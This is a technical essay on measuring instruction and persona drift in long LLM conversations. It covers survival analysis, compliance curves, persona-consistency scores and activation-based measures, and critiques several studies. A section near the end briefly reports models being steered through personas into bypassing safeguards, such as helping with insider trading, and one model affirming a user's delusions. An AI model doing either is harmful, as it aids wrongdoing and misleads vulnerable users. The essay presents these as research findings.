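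When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue conversations in which some replies had been replaced, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on the replacements, and they seldom did. An evaluator who waits for a model to object will therefore miss most of the cases in which it could have spotted the replacement. Evaluators can ask directly instead, but the answer depends on how they ask. Opus 4.5 detected far more of the inserted replies when it could reason before answering or when the question explained what to look for.

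For tests of long conversations, the unannounced returns are the greater concern. Suppose the shop's evaluator plants ten casual replies to see whether the formal clerk becomes casual too. If the model goes back to its usual manner, it will seem resistant to drift, even though ten casual replies in its own style might have affected it more. Wang and colleagues inserted only one earlier reply and gave no standing instructions, so we can't tell from their figures how often this would happen.

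### Reusing a model's own replies

An evaluator can keep much of the control that prewritten turns give without using replies in another model's style. The evaluator runs the scripted conversation once with each model and saves the transcript, which contains that model's own habits and mistakes. The evaluator can then generate turn 24 many times from the same history, or change one part of that history and compare the results, without generating the earlier replies again.

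The histories still differ between models, so the evaluator could also test every model on one shared prefilled history. The gap between a model's two scores shows how much the choice of history matters for that model. The evaluator could also leave out the model's replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, did this with 48 maths problems that the user revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of them when its own replies stayed in the input and 90% when it received only the user's messages. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) uses recorded user messages in a similar way to find out which replies harm performance.

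Saved replies don't suit every experiment. If the customer asks for prices in euros in turn 1 and the evaluator moves that request to turn 20, the saved replies in turns 1 to 19 will follow an instruction that the customer hasn't given yet. The model would have to rewrite those replies, and the two conversations would differ in more than the instruction's position.

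## Which numbers best describe drift over turns?

The full curve of per-turn compliance rates describes drift better than any single number. Summaries are easier to compare, but each leaves out information, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the summary an evaluator picks.

Two invented models each handle many ten-turn conversations for the online shop. Model A has a 20% chance of breaking a rule at every turn. Model B follows every rule through turn 8, then always breaks one in each of turns 9 and 10.

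| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 80% | 80% |
| Compliance in turn 10 | 80% | 0% |
| Change from turn 1 to turn 10 | 0 points | −100 points |
| Regression slope | 0 points per turn | −9.7 points per turn |
| Median turn of first failure | 4 | 9 |
| Share of turns before the first failure | 36% | 80% |
| Conversations without any failure | 11% | 0% |

Only model B drifts, yet a shop whose customers usually leave by turn 8 should choose it.

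### The curve and its summaries

Let $y_{i,t}$ be 1 if the reply in turn $t$ of conversation $i$ satisfies all active constraints, and 0 if it doesn't. With $m$ conversations, the per-turn compliance rate is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_{i,t}$$

Epstein and colleagues use a version with partial credit. The people who wrote their reference answers followed 94% of the instructions on average, so even careful people fall short of 100%.

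The curve doesn't show how failures are distributed across conversations. If compliance is 80% at every turn, each conversation may fail on some turns, or one conversation in five may fail on every turn.

The first-to-last difference, $c_T - c_1$ for conversations of $T$ turns, uses only two points on the curve. Model B's difference is −100 points over ten turns but zero over eight. An unusually hard question in the last turn would also look like drift. Comparing the averages of the first few and last few turns makes the result less sensitive to any single question.

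A regression slope uses every turn. It is the slope of the straight line that best fits the curve:

$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(c_t-\bar c)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar c$ are the averages. For model B this gives −8/82.5, or −9.7 points per turn. Someone who saw only the slope would imagine a steady decline, though nothing happens for eight turns. The fitted line even starts at an impossible 124% and ends at 36%. Fitting log-odds, as Salimi and colleagues did for voice agents, keeps the predictions between 0% and 100% but still smooths over a sudden break.

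The area under the curve, divided by the number of turns, is the average compliance rate $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t$. Some software joins the points with straight lines and so gives the first and last turns half weight, which would raise model B's average to 83%. The average suits an operator who wants to know how many compliant replies to expect in total. It can't measure drift, because it would be the same if the turns came in reverse order.

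In *Multi-IF*, He and colleagues call it forgetting when a model breaks an instruction that it followed in an earlier turn. A forgetting ratio puts a number on this. In its simplest form, it compares each turn with the one before:

$$F_t = \frac{\text{instructions followed in turn } t-1 \text{ but broken in turn } t}{\text{instructions followed in turn } t-1}$$

With a single instruction, model A has a forgetting ratio of 20% in every turn, although it forgets nothing. Model B's ratio is zero through turn 8, 100% in turn 9 and undefined in turn 10, because the model had already broken the instruction in turn 9. An evaluator should also check how often a model breaks an instruction that it broke in the turn before. For model A that rate is also 20%, so an earlier failure makes no difference, whereas a model that had lost the instruction would keep breaking it.

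### Time to first failure

Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying how long it takes until something happens. In medicine the event may be a patient's death, and here it is the first broken rule. If $T_i$ is the turn in which conversation $i$ first fails, the survival curve gives the chance that a conversation is still faultless after turn $t$:

$$S(t) = \Pr(T_i > t)$$

The hazard is the chance that a conversation which has been faultless so far fails in turn $t$:

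$$h(t) = \Pr(T_i = t \mid T_i \ge t)$$

To be faultless after turn $t$, a conversation has to get past every turn up to then, so

$$S(t) = (1-h(1)) \times (1-h(2)) \times \cdots \times (1-h(t))$$

Model A has a hazard of 20% in every turn. Its survival curve falls to 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% over the first four turns, which puts the median first failure at turn 4. After turn 10 the curve is at $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. Model B has a hazard of zero for eight turns and 100% in turn 9. The hazard shows whether the risk of failure is growing. A fall in the survival curve is not evidence of drift, because the curve can never rise and it falls even when the hazard is constant, as in Model A.

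This matters for the results of Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SysBench*, who tested 16 models on 500 system prompts with five user messages each. Their session stability rate is the share of turns a model completes before its first failure:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of turns and $R_t$ is the share of conversations that are still faultless after turn $t$, so the rate is the average height of the survival curve. GPT-4o scored highest, at 54.4%. Qin and colleagues also fitted a slope to $R_t$ as a sign of how quickly each model degrades. But model A's $R_t$ falls from 80% to 33% over five turns even though the model does not degrade.

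The hazard can be recovered from their figures by comparing each $R_t$ with the one before. These are the results for the 356 conversations in which later messages depend on earlier ones:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, still faultless | 84.8% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 43.3% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o, hazard | 15% | 19% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, still faultless | 78.7% | 58.1% | 41.9% | 27.8% | 16.3% |
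| Qwen2.5-72B, hazard | 21% | 26% | 28% | 34% | 41% |

The two survival curves have similar slopes, about −13 and −16 points per turn, but GPT-4o's risk of failure barely changes after turn 2, while Qwen2.5-72B's doubles between the first turn and the last. The later questions may have been harder for Qwen, so the doubling doesn't prove that longer conversations cause more failures. However, conversations that reach turn 5 without a failure are probably easier than average, so the true rise is probably steeper than the table shows.

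In the other 144 conversations, each message doesn't depend on the others. The paper's table mistakenly repeats each model's overall score instead of giving its score for these conversations. GPT-4o's session stability on them is 48.9%, not the 54.4% printed in the table.

### Conversations that end without a failure

Some conversations end before the model fails, either because the test reaches its turn limit or because the customer finds what they wanted and leaves. The evaluator knows only that any failure would have come later. Statisticians call such conversations censored.

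Suppose the shop examines 100 conversations. Ten fail in turn 1, and 30 other customers leave after a faultless first turn. Of the 60 that continue, six fail in turn 2. Counting the 30 as faultless through turn 2 gives a survival rate of 84%, and leaving them out altogether gives 54 out of 70, or 77%. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each conversation for as long as it lasts:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_u}{n_u}\right)$$

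where $n_u$ is the number of conversations that enter turn $u$ without a failure and $d_u$ is the number that fail in it. This gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

The method assumes that conversations that stopped before failing would have gone on to fail as often as those that continued. A fixed turn limit doesn't violate this assumption, because it applies to every conversation. But if customers leave because the assistant is becoming vague or rude, the worst conversations end just before they would have counted as failures, and the curve is too high.

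If fewer than half the conversations fail, there is no median time to first failure. An evaluator can instead use the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the survival curve up to a chosen turn. This equals SysBench's session stability multiplied by the number of turns, apart from a small difference in how one counts the first turn.

None of these figures covers what happens after the first failure. An assistant that gets one price wrong in turn 4 and none afterwards has the same time to first failure as one that gets every price wrong from turn 4 on, so evaluators who stop at the first failure can't tell them apart.

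### Two studies that use survival analysis

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on academic questions. It kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. The user then pushed back up to eight times, for example by citing an expert, pleading or pretending to agree with a wrong answer. The event was the model's first wrong answer, and conversations with no wrong answer after all eight rounds were censored. The data covered 36,951 turns.

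The researchers tried three kinds of statistical model to predict when a conversation would fail:

- A Cox model starts from a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ and multiplies it by a factor that depends on features of the conversation $X$, so that $h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta X}$.
- An accelerated failure time model assumes that the features stretch or shrink the time until failure.
- A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes no particular formula.

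The best accelerated failure time models put 87.4% of comparable pairs of conversations in the right order, against 86.1% to 86.8% for the Cox models and 84.5% for the forest. The average squared error of their predicted probabilities was also lower, at about 0.18 compared with 0.34 for Cox, but this difference may be weak evidence that they are better. One of them had an error of 0.000 in turn 8, which is too low for a real forecast of chatbot mistakes. The scoring probably treated every conversation as over at the turn limit, including those that never failed.

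One predictor was the change in meaning between consecutive user messages, measured as

$$1-\cos(e_{t-1},e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is a list of numbers that represents the message in turn $t$. The paper calls this drift, although it describes the user's messages and not the model's behaviour. Sudden changes went with a much higher risk of failure. GPT-4o's estimated hazard ratio was about 4.7.

A larger total change over a conversation, by contrast, appeared to protect models, and Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models adapt. At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The total can only grow while a conversation lasts, and the accelerated failure time models use summaries of whole conversations, so conversations that survive longer have higher totals whether or not the changes help. The paper also contradicts itself, because it defines its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations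 with the highest totals and reports that their median survival was only 4.2 rounds.

The researchers turned one model into an alarm that estimates the risk of failure within the next two turns, $1 - S(t+2)/S(t)$. In 140 test conversations, it went off before the failure in 76% of those that failed and gave a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't. A plain threshold on the change between messages gave early warnings in 62% and false alarms in 32%. They ran the alarm on recorded conversations, so nobody knows whether acting on it would have prevented any mistakes.

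Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, combined survival analysis with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model chose to wait or to eat. The experiment covered eight models and 84,540 runs. It varied the persona's age, how much the persona craved marshmallows, whether it could see what others chose, and whether it had to question itself first, which made 64 combinations per model.

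Because every combination occurs, the effect of one change doesn't get mixed up with the effect of another. The researchers estimated these effects with

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i\beta$$

where $X_i$ records the model and the conditions of run $i$. Each step has its own baseline $\alpha_t$, so the hazard can rise, fall or jump over time.

Persona had the largest effect. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one, and 5.6 times as high for a senior. If an adult persona's chance of eating at a given step (the hazard) is 1%, a child's is about 8%. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing the others' choices had no detectable effect. Across steps, the hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, peaked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B.

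The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a measurement of drift. The rules allowed a model to eat at any time, so eating broke no instruction, and a model that eats while playing a greedy child may be playing the role well. The reported timing is also unreliable. The model waited to the end in more than 80% of runs, so there is no overall median. The paper gives a median of about 17 steps for the runs in which the model ate. But it also gives an average of 16.47 steps over all runs, which is only possible if the runs in which the model ate ended within about five steps on average.

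### Ending a conversation when the user loses patience

Jia et al. do allow for recovery. In *EvolIF*, the benchmark they built for *One Battle After Another*, the simulated user starts with three points of patience. The user loses a point whenever a reply breaks any active constraint and regains all three after a fully compliant reply:

$$P_t = \begin{cases} P_{t-1}-1 & \text{if the reply in turn } t \text{ fails} \\ 3 & \text{if it succeeds}\end{cases}$$

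The conversation ends when $P_t$ reaches zero, which takes three failures in a row.

For a conversation of $N$ turns, let $f_t$ be the share of active constraints that the reply in turn $t$ satisfies, and let $s_t$ be 1 if it satisfies all of them and 0 otherwise. The benchmark computes six measures for each conversation and averages them over 150 conversations:

| Measure | Formula for one conversation | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick |
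|---|---|---|---|
| Length | $N$ | 19.3 | 8.1 |
| Accuracy | $\sum_t f_t$ | 17.1 | 5.2 |
| Success | $\sum_t s_t$ | 14.1 | 3.9 |
| Longest run | most consecutive turns with $s_t = 1$ | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Recovery | $\sum_{t\ge2}(1-s_{t-1})\,s_t \,/\, \sum_{t\ge2}(1-s_{t-1})$ | 29% | 19% |
| Stability | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_t s_t$ | 66% | 39% |

"Accuracy" and "success" are totals, so they go up when a conversation lasts longer. Recovery is the share of failures followed by a success in the next turn.

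Stability can't reach 100%, because every completed conversation ends with three failures. Jia et al. point out that a model can score at most $(N-3)/N$ in a conversation of $N$ turns, which is 50% for six turns and 90% for 30. This limit keeps scores low in short conversations, which count as much as long ones. That helps explain why GPT-5 has a stability of 66% even though 73% of all its replies were fully compliant.

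The patience rule favours models whose failures are scattered. If model B kept failing after turn 10, its conversations would end in turn 11, with a stability of 8/11, or 73%. Model A's would end only when it happened to fail three times in a row, which takes 155 turns on average. SysBench's session stability ranks B far above A, but *EvolIF* reverses the order.

GPT-5's failures cluster. If 27% of its replies failed independently, its conversations would last about 68 turns on average, but they lasted 19. It would also recover from about 60% of failures, even allowing for the three that end each conversation, but it recovered from 29%. The model may repeat its mistakes, or some conversations may be much harder than others. Constraints also accumulate as the user adds them, so late failures are more likely to occur together. The averages don't show which of these causes the clustering.

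Jia et al. acknowledge that the choice of three points is arbitrary, so they also tried one and two. They conclude that patience widens the gap between models, because GPT-5's lead over Llama 4 Maverick in accumulated accuracy grew from 5.0 turns with one point to 11.9 with three. However, the ratio of GPT-5's score to Llama's fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.3. More patience also moved Grok 4 Fast, which recovered from only 16% of its failures, from fourth place to sixth.

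The paper's survival curves show the share of conversations still running, not the share without a failure. Half of the leading models' conversations had ended by about turn 15, and half of the other models' by about turn 10. Many conversations ended around turns 4–5 and 11–12, which the researchers attribute to a shared limit on how much complexity models can handle. The first cluster is partly due to the rule for ending conversations, since none can end before turn 3 and the weakest ones end soon after.

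### Who is left in the late turns?

A stopping rule also distorts the per-turn compliance rate if the evaluator computes it only from conversations that are still running. Suppose a model complies 95% of the time in easy conversations and 60% of the time in hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the test ends at the first failure. Average compliance in turn 1 is 78%. By turn 10, 63% of the easy conversations remain but only 1% of the hard ones, so average compliance rises to 94%. The model seems to improve although its behaviour never changes, and the same effect could hide a real decline.

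The effect is weaker with *EvolIF*'s three points of patience, but it goes in the same direction. Dropping conversations that outgrow the context window or crash the test software causes the same problem.

The best remedy is to continue every conversation to a fixed length, even if the model fails, as *SEQUOR* did with its 50 turns. When real customers leave early, the evaluator should instead report how many conversations remain at each turn and compare early replies between the conversations that ended and those that continued. If the shorter conversations were already worse at turn 2, the average for later turns is probably too high.

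### Does drift level off?

Describing drift with a slope assumes that compliance keeps falling at the same rate. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose instead that a model drifts from its instructions up to a certain level, then fluctuates around that level.

They measure how far the tested model is from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation. Both models assign probabilities to possible next tokens. If $q_t(y)$ is the tested model's probability for token $y$ in turn $t$ and $p_t(y)$ is the reference model's, the divergence is

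$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The proposed rule for how it changes is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. Suppose $g_t$ closes half the distance to a level of 10 in every turn. Without noise or reminders, a divergence of 2 would then rise to 6, 8 and 9, and one of 18 would fall to 14, 12 and 11. To estimate the level from data, the researchers fit a straight line to the changes:

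$$D_{t+1}-D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

The divergence stops changing on average when $a + bD = 0$, or $D = -a/b$. In the example, $a$ is 5 and $b$ is −0.5, so this level is 10.

Dongre and colleagues ran two experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B. In the first, which lasted eight turns, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In the second, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in a test of shopping and airline assistants. Divergence rose and fell in both experiments, without sustained growth. In the second experiment, reminding the models of the goal in turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge's rating rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

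It is plausible that drift can level off. Even the invented model in the previous section that copies its own mistakes would eventually settle at 75% compliance. But the evidence for a force that pulls models back is weak. Suppose each turn's divergence is a random number around 15, unrelated to the turn before. An unusually high value will then usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted line will have $b = -1$, $a = 15$ and a level of 15. Llama 3.1 70B's fitted values in the first experiment are close to these, with $b = -1.05$, $a = 15.5$ and a level of 14.8, so the fit gives no evidence that one turn affects the next.

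One of the fits contradicts the theory. The line can be rewritten as $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t$, which settles only if $b$ lies between −2 and 0. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, $b$ is −2.44, so the divergence would swing back and forth more widely each turn. The likely cause is too little data. Eight turns give seven changes, and the reported rank correlations are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be if each fit used seven points.

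Reminders also had mixed effects in the first experiment. They lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama model but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, although the paper describes a consistent fall.

A model can also diverge from GPT-4.1 without breaking an instruction, for example by choosing quite different words but still writing three formal bullet points. A plateau over eight turns doesn't rule out a decline by turn 50, which *SEQUOR* measured in most of its models. To test for levelling off, an evaluator could fit a straight line and a flattening curve to the first 30 turns of a 50-turn test, then see which better predicts the last 20.

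### How much data does a long conversation provide?

The 10,000 replies in 200 conversations of 50 turns are not independent observations, because some conversations are harder than others throughout and a mistake in one turn can lead to another in the next. When Qin and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with correct ones, later replies improved, mainly in conversations whose messages build on each other.

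If $\rho$ is the correlation between two replies from the same conversation, $m$ conversations of $T$ turns are worth about

$$\frac{mT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent replies when one estimates the average compliance rate. With $\rho = 0.3$, the 10,000 replies are worth about 640. For a compliance rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 3 points, not the 0.8 points that a formula for independent replies would give.

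An evaluator doesn't need to know $\rho$ to get the margin right. The usual method is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw 200 conversations at random from the 200 available. After each draw, put the conversation back, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all 50 turns of each conversation together and in order.
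3. Recalculate the statistic, such as the slope or the median first failure.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Dongre and colleagues resampled whole conversations, which preserves the link between turns but can't make up for the small number of turns. Resampling single replies would break that link and usually make the confidence interval for the average far too narrow.

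The number of conversations therefore matters more than the number of turns. Jia et al. found that the ranking of their ten models was already fairly stable with 30 conversations, but the scores were less so. GPT-5's stability score was 71.2% with 30 conversations and 66.4% with all 150, a difference almost as large as its lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

When two models receive the same scripted user messages, the evaluator should resample whole scripts, keeping both models' results for each script together. Script difficulty affects both models alike, so it largely cancels out of the difference between them. Studies that reuse questions need the same treatment. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, all nine models answered the same 700 questions, so one confusing question could produce nine related failures. *Time-to-Inconsistency* accounted for links between turns of the same conversation, but to account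 for shared questions too, it would need to resample whole questions, keeping all nine models' conversations for each question together.

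## How is a drifting persona measured?

Drift statistics depend on judging each reply, but a reply often gives evaluators no evidence of whether the model is keeping to its persona. If the online shop's assistant writes "The coat costs €89.00", a program can confirm that the currency and decimals are right. But almost any character could say the same sentence, so it doesn't show whether the model is still playing the formal clerk. Counting such replies as passes would inflate the score, as it does when a format rule doesn't apply to a reply.

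Some variation also fits the persona. A courteous clerk may be brisk with a customer in a hurry and gentle with one who needs a coat for a funeral. Contractions in ten replies in a row are strong evidence of drift, unlike a single contraction in turn 9.

Even people disagree about whether a single line is consistent. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had thirty annotators rate the consistency of lines from simulated conversations. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 71% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of conversation. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.21 to 0.26.

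### Judging each line

Abdulhai and colleagues define three scores. In each, a judge $J(x,y)$ returns 1 if text $y$ is consistent with text $x$ and 0 if it isn't. Let $P$ be the persona description and $r_1, \ldots, r_T$ the model's lines. The prompt-to-line score is the share of lines that fit the description:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

The line-to-line score compares each line with every earlier one, and a single contradiction is enough to fail it:

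$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\ \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

The third score uses $K$ questions about the persona, such as whether the clerk is on first-name terms with customers. It compares the answer in the description, $a_k$, with the answer that a reader would infer from the conversation so far, $\hat a_{t,k}$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

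The researchers applied these scores to three small open models playing students, therapy patients and casual conversation partners over 10 to 60 turns. In casual conversation, Llama 8B scored 0.62 on prompt-to-line, 0.99 on line-to-line and 0.75 on the questions. It strayed from its description in almost four lines out of ten but hardly ever contradicted itself, so it was probably playing a fairly stable character other than the assigned one.

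Like any average over turns, these scores can't show drift, so an evaluator also has to plot $J(P, r_t)$ separately for each turn.

Judge errors also lower the line-to-line score more in longer conversations, because later lines go through more comparisons. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of pairs as contradictions, with each error independent of the others. A perfectly consistent character would then score 0.95 over 10 lines but only 0.75 over 60. Llama scored 0.99 in casual conversation, so the judge in this study must have made fewer such mistakes there, but an evaluator should still measure the error rate before comparing conversations of different lengths.

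The question score may react too slowly because it draws on the whole conversation up to each turn. Thirty formal replies could outweigh three recent casual ones. It was also the hardest score to judge. In casual conversation, the judge agreed with people on 94% of line-to-line verdicts but only 50% of question verdicts.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may penalise justified changes. They want a simulated patient with depression to stay depressed, because models tend to act "cured" after a few turns. But a patient who slowly improves with good therapy is behaving realistically, and a judge with a fixed description would mark the improvement as inconsistent.

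A simulated persona can also be compared with the real person it imitates. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, with each model playing a real participant. They trained classifiers on transcripts to recognise each participant's speech, then compared the first and last tenth of each simulation. For models trained on the transcripts, the share of lines classified as the real person's changed by 2 to 14 percentage points. However, the models only ever received the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so this test can't show how a long history affects a persona.

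### Asking the same questions again

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask the model three fixed questions before the conversation starts and repeat them at set turns. One is "What motivates you at this stage of your life?", and the others are about values and coping with stress. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as *Time-to-Inconsistency* did with user messages. If $e_0$ is the embedding of the first answer to a question and $e_t$ that of the answer at turn $t$, the drift score is

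$$\text{drift}_t = 1 - \cos(e_0, e_t)$$

The score is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and can be at most 2. Luo and Laban plot it over turns and summarise it by the area under the curve.

This method doesn't need a judge, but a score such as 0.2 means little by itself. An evaluator could compare it with the distance between answers to slightly different wordings of the question, and with the distance between two different personas' answers. Embeddings can also place opposite statements close together when they share most of their words. A change from "I never push customers to buy" to "I always push customers to buy" might score as small, though it reverses the clerk's principles.

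The researchers used the score to test whether the way software labels messages between two models affects drift. For each of three models, they ran 150 conversations of up to 20 messages, first with ordinary role labels and then with labels that marked each message as the model's own or its partner's. The new labels lowered GPT-4o-mini's average drift by 0.024 to 0.042, depending on the question. They also lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's drift on values and stress but had no clear effect on motivation.

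Labels mattered much more for echoing, in which one model takes on its partner's role. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on the models, and in none with the new labels. If a simulated customer suddenly starts quoting prices, evaluators should therefore check the labels before concluding that the model is at fault. They should also check the judge, which still reported echoing in 3% to 24% of the conversations in which people found none.

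### Can the question bring the persona back?

If an evaluator asks a model playing a clerk in turn 10 how a clerk should address customers, the question and answer may steer the model back toward its role. Its replies could then become more formal from turn 11 on, so the test would reduce the drift it was meant to measure.

The solution is to ask in a separate copy of the conversation:

1. Stop after a chosen turn and copy the system prompt and the history.
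2. Add the question to the copy and record the answer.
3. Discard the copy and continue the original conversation, which contains neither the question nor the answer.

Luo and Laban ask their probe question in a copy of the conversation before every turn they test, and Li and colleagues also kept the probes behind their drift curve out of the transcript. However, the question can still remind the model of its role within the copy, so the answer may be more in character than anything the model would write unprompted.

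Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, measured the size of this difference. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, played students with different levels of ADHD symptoms and talked to a friend about school for nine turns. After turns 3, 6 and 9, each model filled in a symptom questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation. Three judges who didn't know the assigned persona rated the last three turns on a matching questionnaire. Both questionnaires are scored from 0 to 36.

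For students with strong symptoms, the model's own score rose by 0.1 points between the first and last checks, while the judges' score fell by 4.0. The models could still describe the character when asked, but they showed less of it in what they wrote. *Stable Personas*, an earlier study of seven models by the same researchers, found the same pattern, with the models' own scores rising by 0.2 and the judges' falling by 3.5. The judges in that study also agreed with each other less as the conversation went on, so their later ratings are less reliable.

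A model's ratings of itself can be misleading even before a conversation begins. When Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told models only "You are a student", the models gave themselves 18.2 points on average, as many as the persona with moderate ADHD, but judges gave the models' descriptions of a school day only 4.4.

The judges' scores may have fallen because the friend moved on to subjects that gave the student fewer chances to show symptoms, and not because the persona faded. In a second version, the researchers replaced the friend with nine fixed messages about lectures, group work and homework, and the fall shrank from 4.0 points to 0.1. Either these messages maintained the persona or they only gave the model regular chances to show it.

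An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by copying the free conversation after nine turns and asking about a lecture only in the copy. If judges rate that answer as highly as an early one, the model could still adopt the persona, but the conversation had stopped prompting it to.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers train chatbots to behave as a helpful assistant by default, and a model can drift from this persona as well as from one assigned in the conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked this drift using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

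They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five different system prompts per role. It also answered the questions as itself. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that a judge considered in character. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for the default assistant and the average for the roles:

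$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The position of the reply in turn $t$ on the axis is $h_t \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$, where $h_t$ is the average activation over the reply's tokens and $v$ is the direction of the axis. If this value falls from turn to turn, the model's internal state is becoming less like its usual state as an assistant.

The researchers then had three other models play users in coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They ran 100 conversations in each domain, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models drifted only slightly during coding and writing, staying within their normal range, but moved far outside it in therapy and philosophy, whichever model played the user.

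Drift may depend more on what the user says than on the length of the conversation. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe inner experience pulled them away. So a therapy conversation may drift because the user's messages become more emotional. To test whether length matters, an evaluator could send the message from turn 15 in a new conversation, although it might not make sense without the earlier turns.

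A model can also return to its usual character. In one example, a user got Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, then asked a series of ordinary how-to questions. Qwen moved back into its normal range, and in half of the reruns it refused the next harmful request.

Lu and colleagues tested how position relates to behaviour by giving models a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. Models that had moved further from the assistant end complied more often, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. For instance, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more harmful. The axis can show that a model has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it or what the model will do.

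The axis also seems to influence behaviour. When the researchers stopped activations along the axis from falling below a typical value, Qwen and Llama gave nearly 60% fewer harmful replies to prompts that used a persona to get around their safeguards. Their scores on four general tests hardly changed. In another experiment, Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the limit in place, Qwen hedged instead of encouraging the user.

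For the online shop, the axis would measure drift poorly because it doesn't describe the assigned persona. If the shop's assistant played a sarcastic pirate, a move towards the assistant end would be a sign of failure. An evaluator could compute a separate direction for the pirate, but this requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for their best models. Lu and colleagues didn't test any frontier models or models with reasoning turned on.

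### Where do free conversations end up?

Researchers can also let models talk freely and look for endings that recur. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that Anthropic found more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points.

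Ko and Geiping looked for such states in 20-turn debates about 20 controversial topics. In some, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides, and in others two different models did. They computed an embedding of each reply and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how a model argued more than the topic itself. They then compared where different models' conversations ended.

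Their separation score for model $A$ divides its distance from the nearest other model by its own spread:

$$S(A) = \frac{\min_{B \ne A} d^2(A,B)}{W(A)}$$

$W(A)$ is the average squared distance of $A$'s final replies from their centre $\mu_A$, and $d^2(A,B)$ is the average squared distance between $A$'s final replies and $B$'s. All eight models scored above 1, from 1.50 to 4.08, which Ko and Geiping interpret as separate regions. But no model could have scored below 1, because

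$$d^2(A,B) = W(A) + W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

Two models whose final replies had the same centre and spread would score 2, so a score above 1 isn't evidence that their final replies differ.

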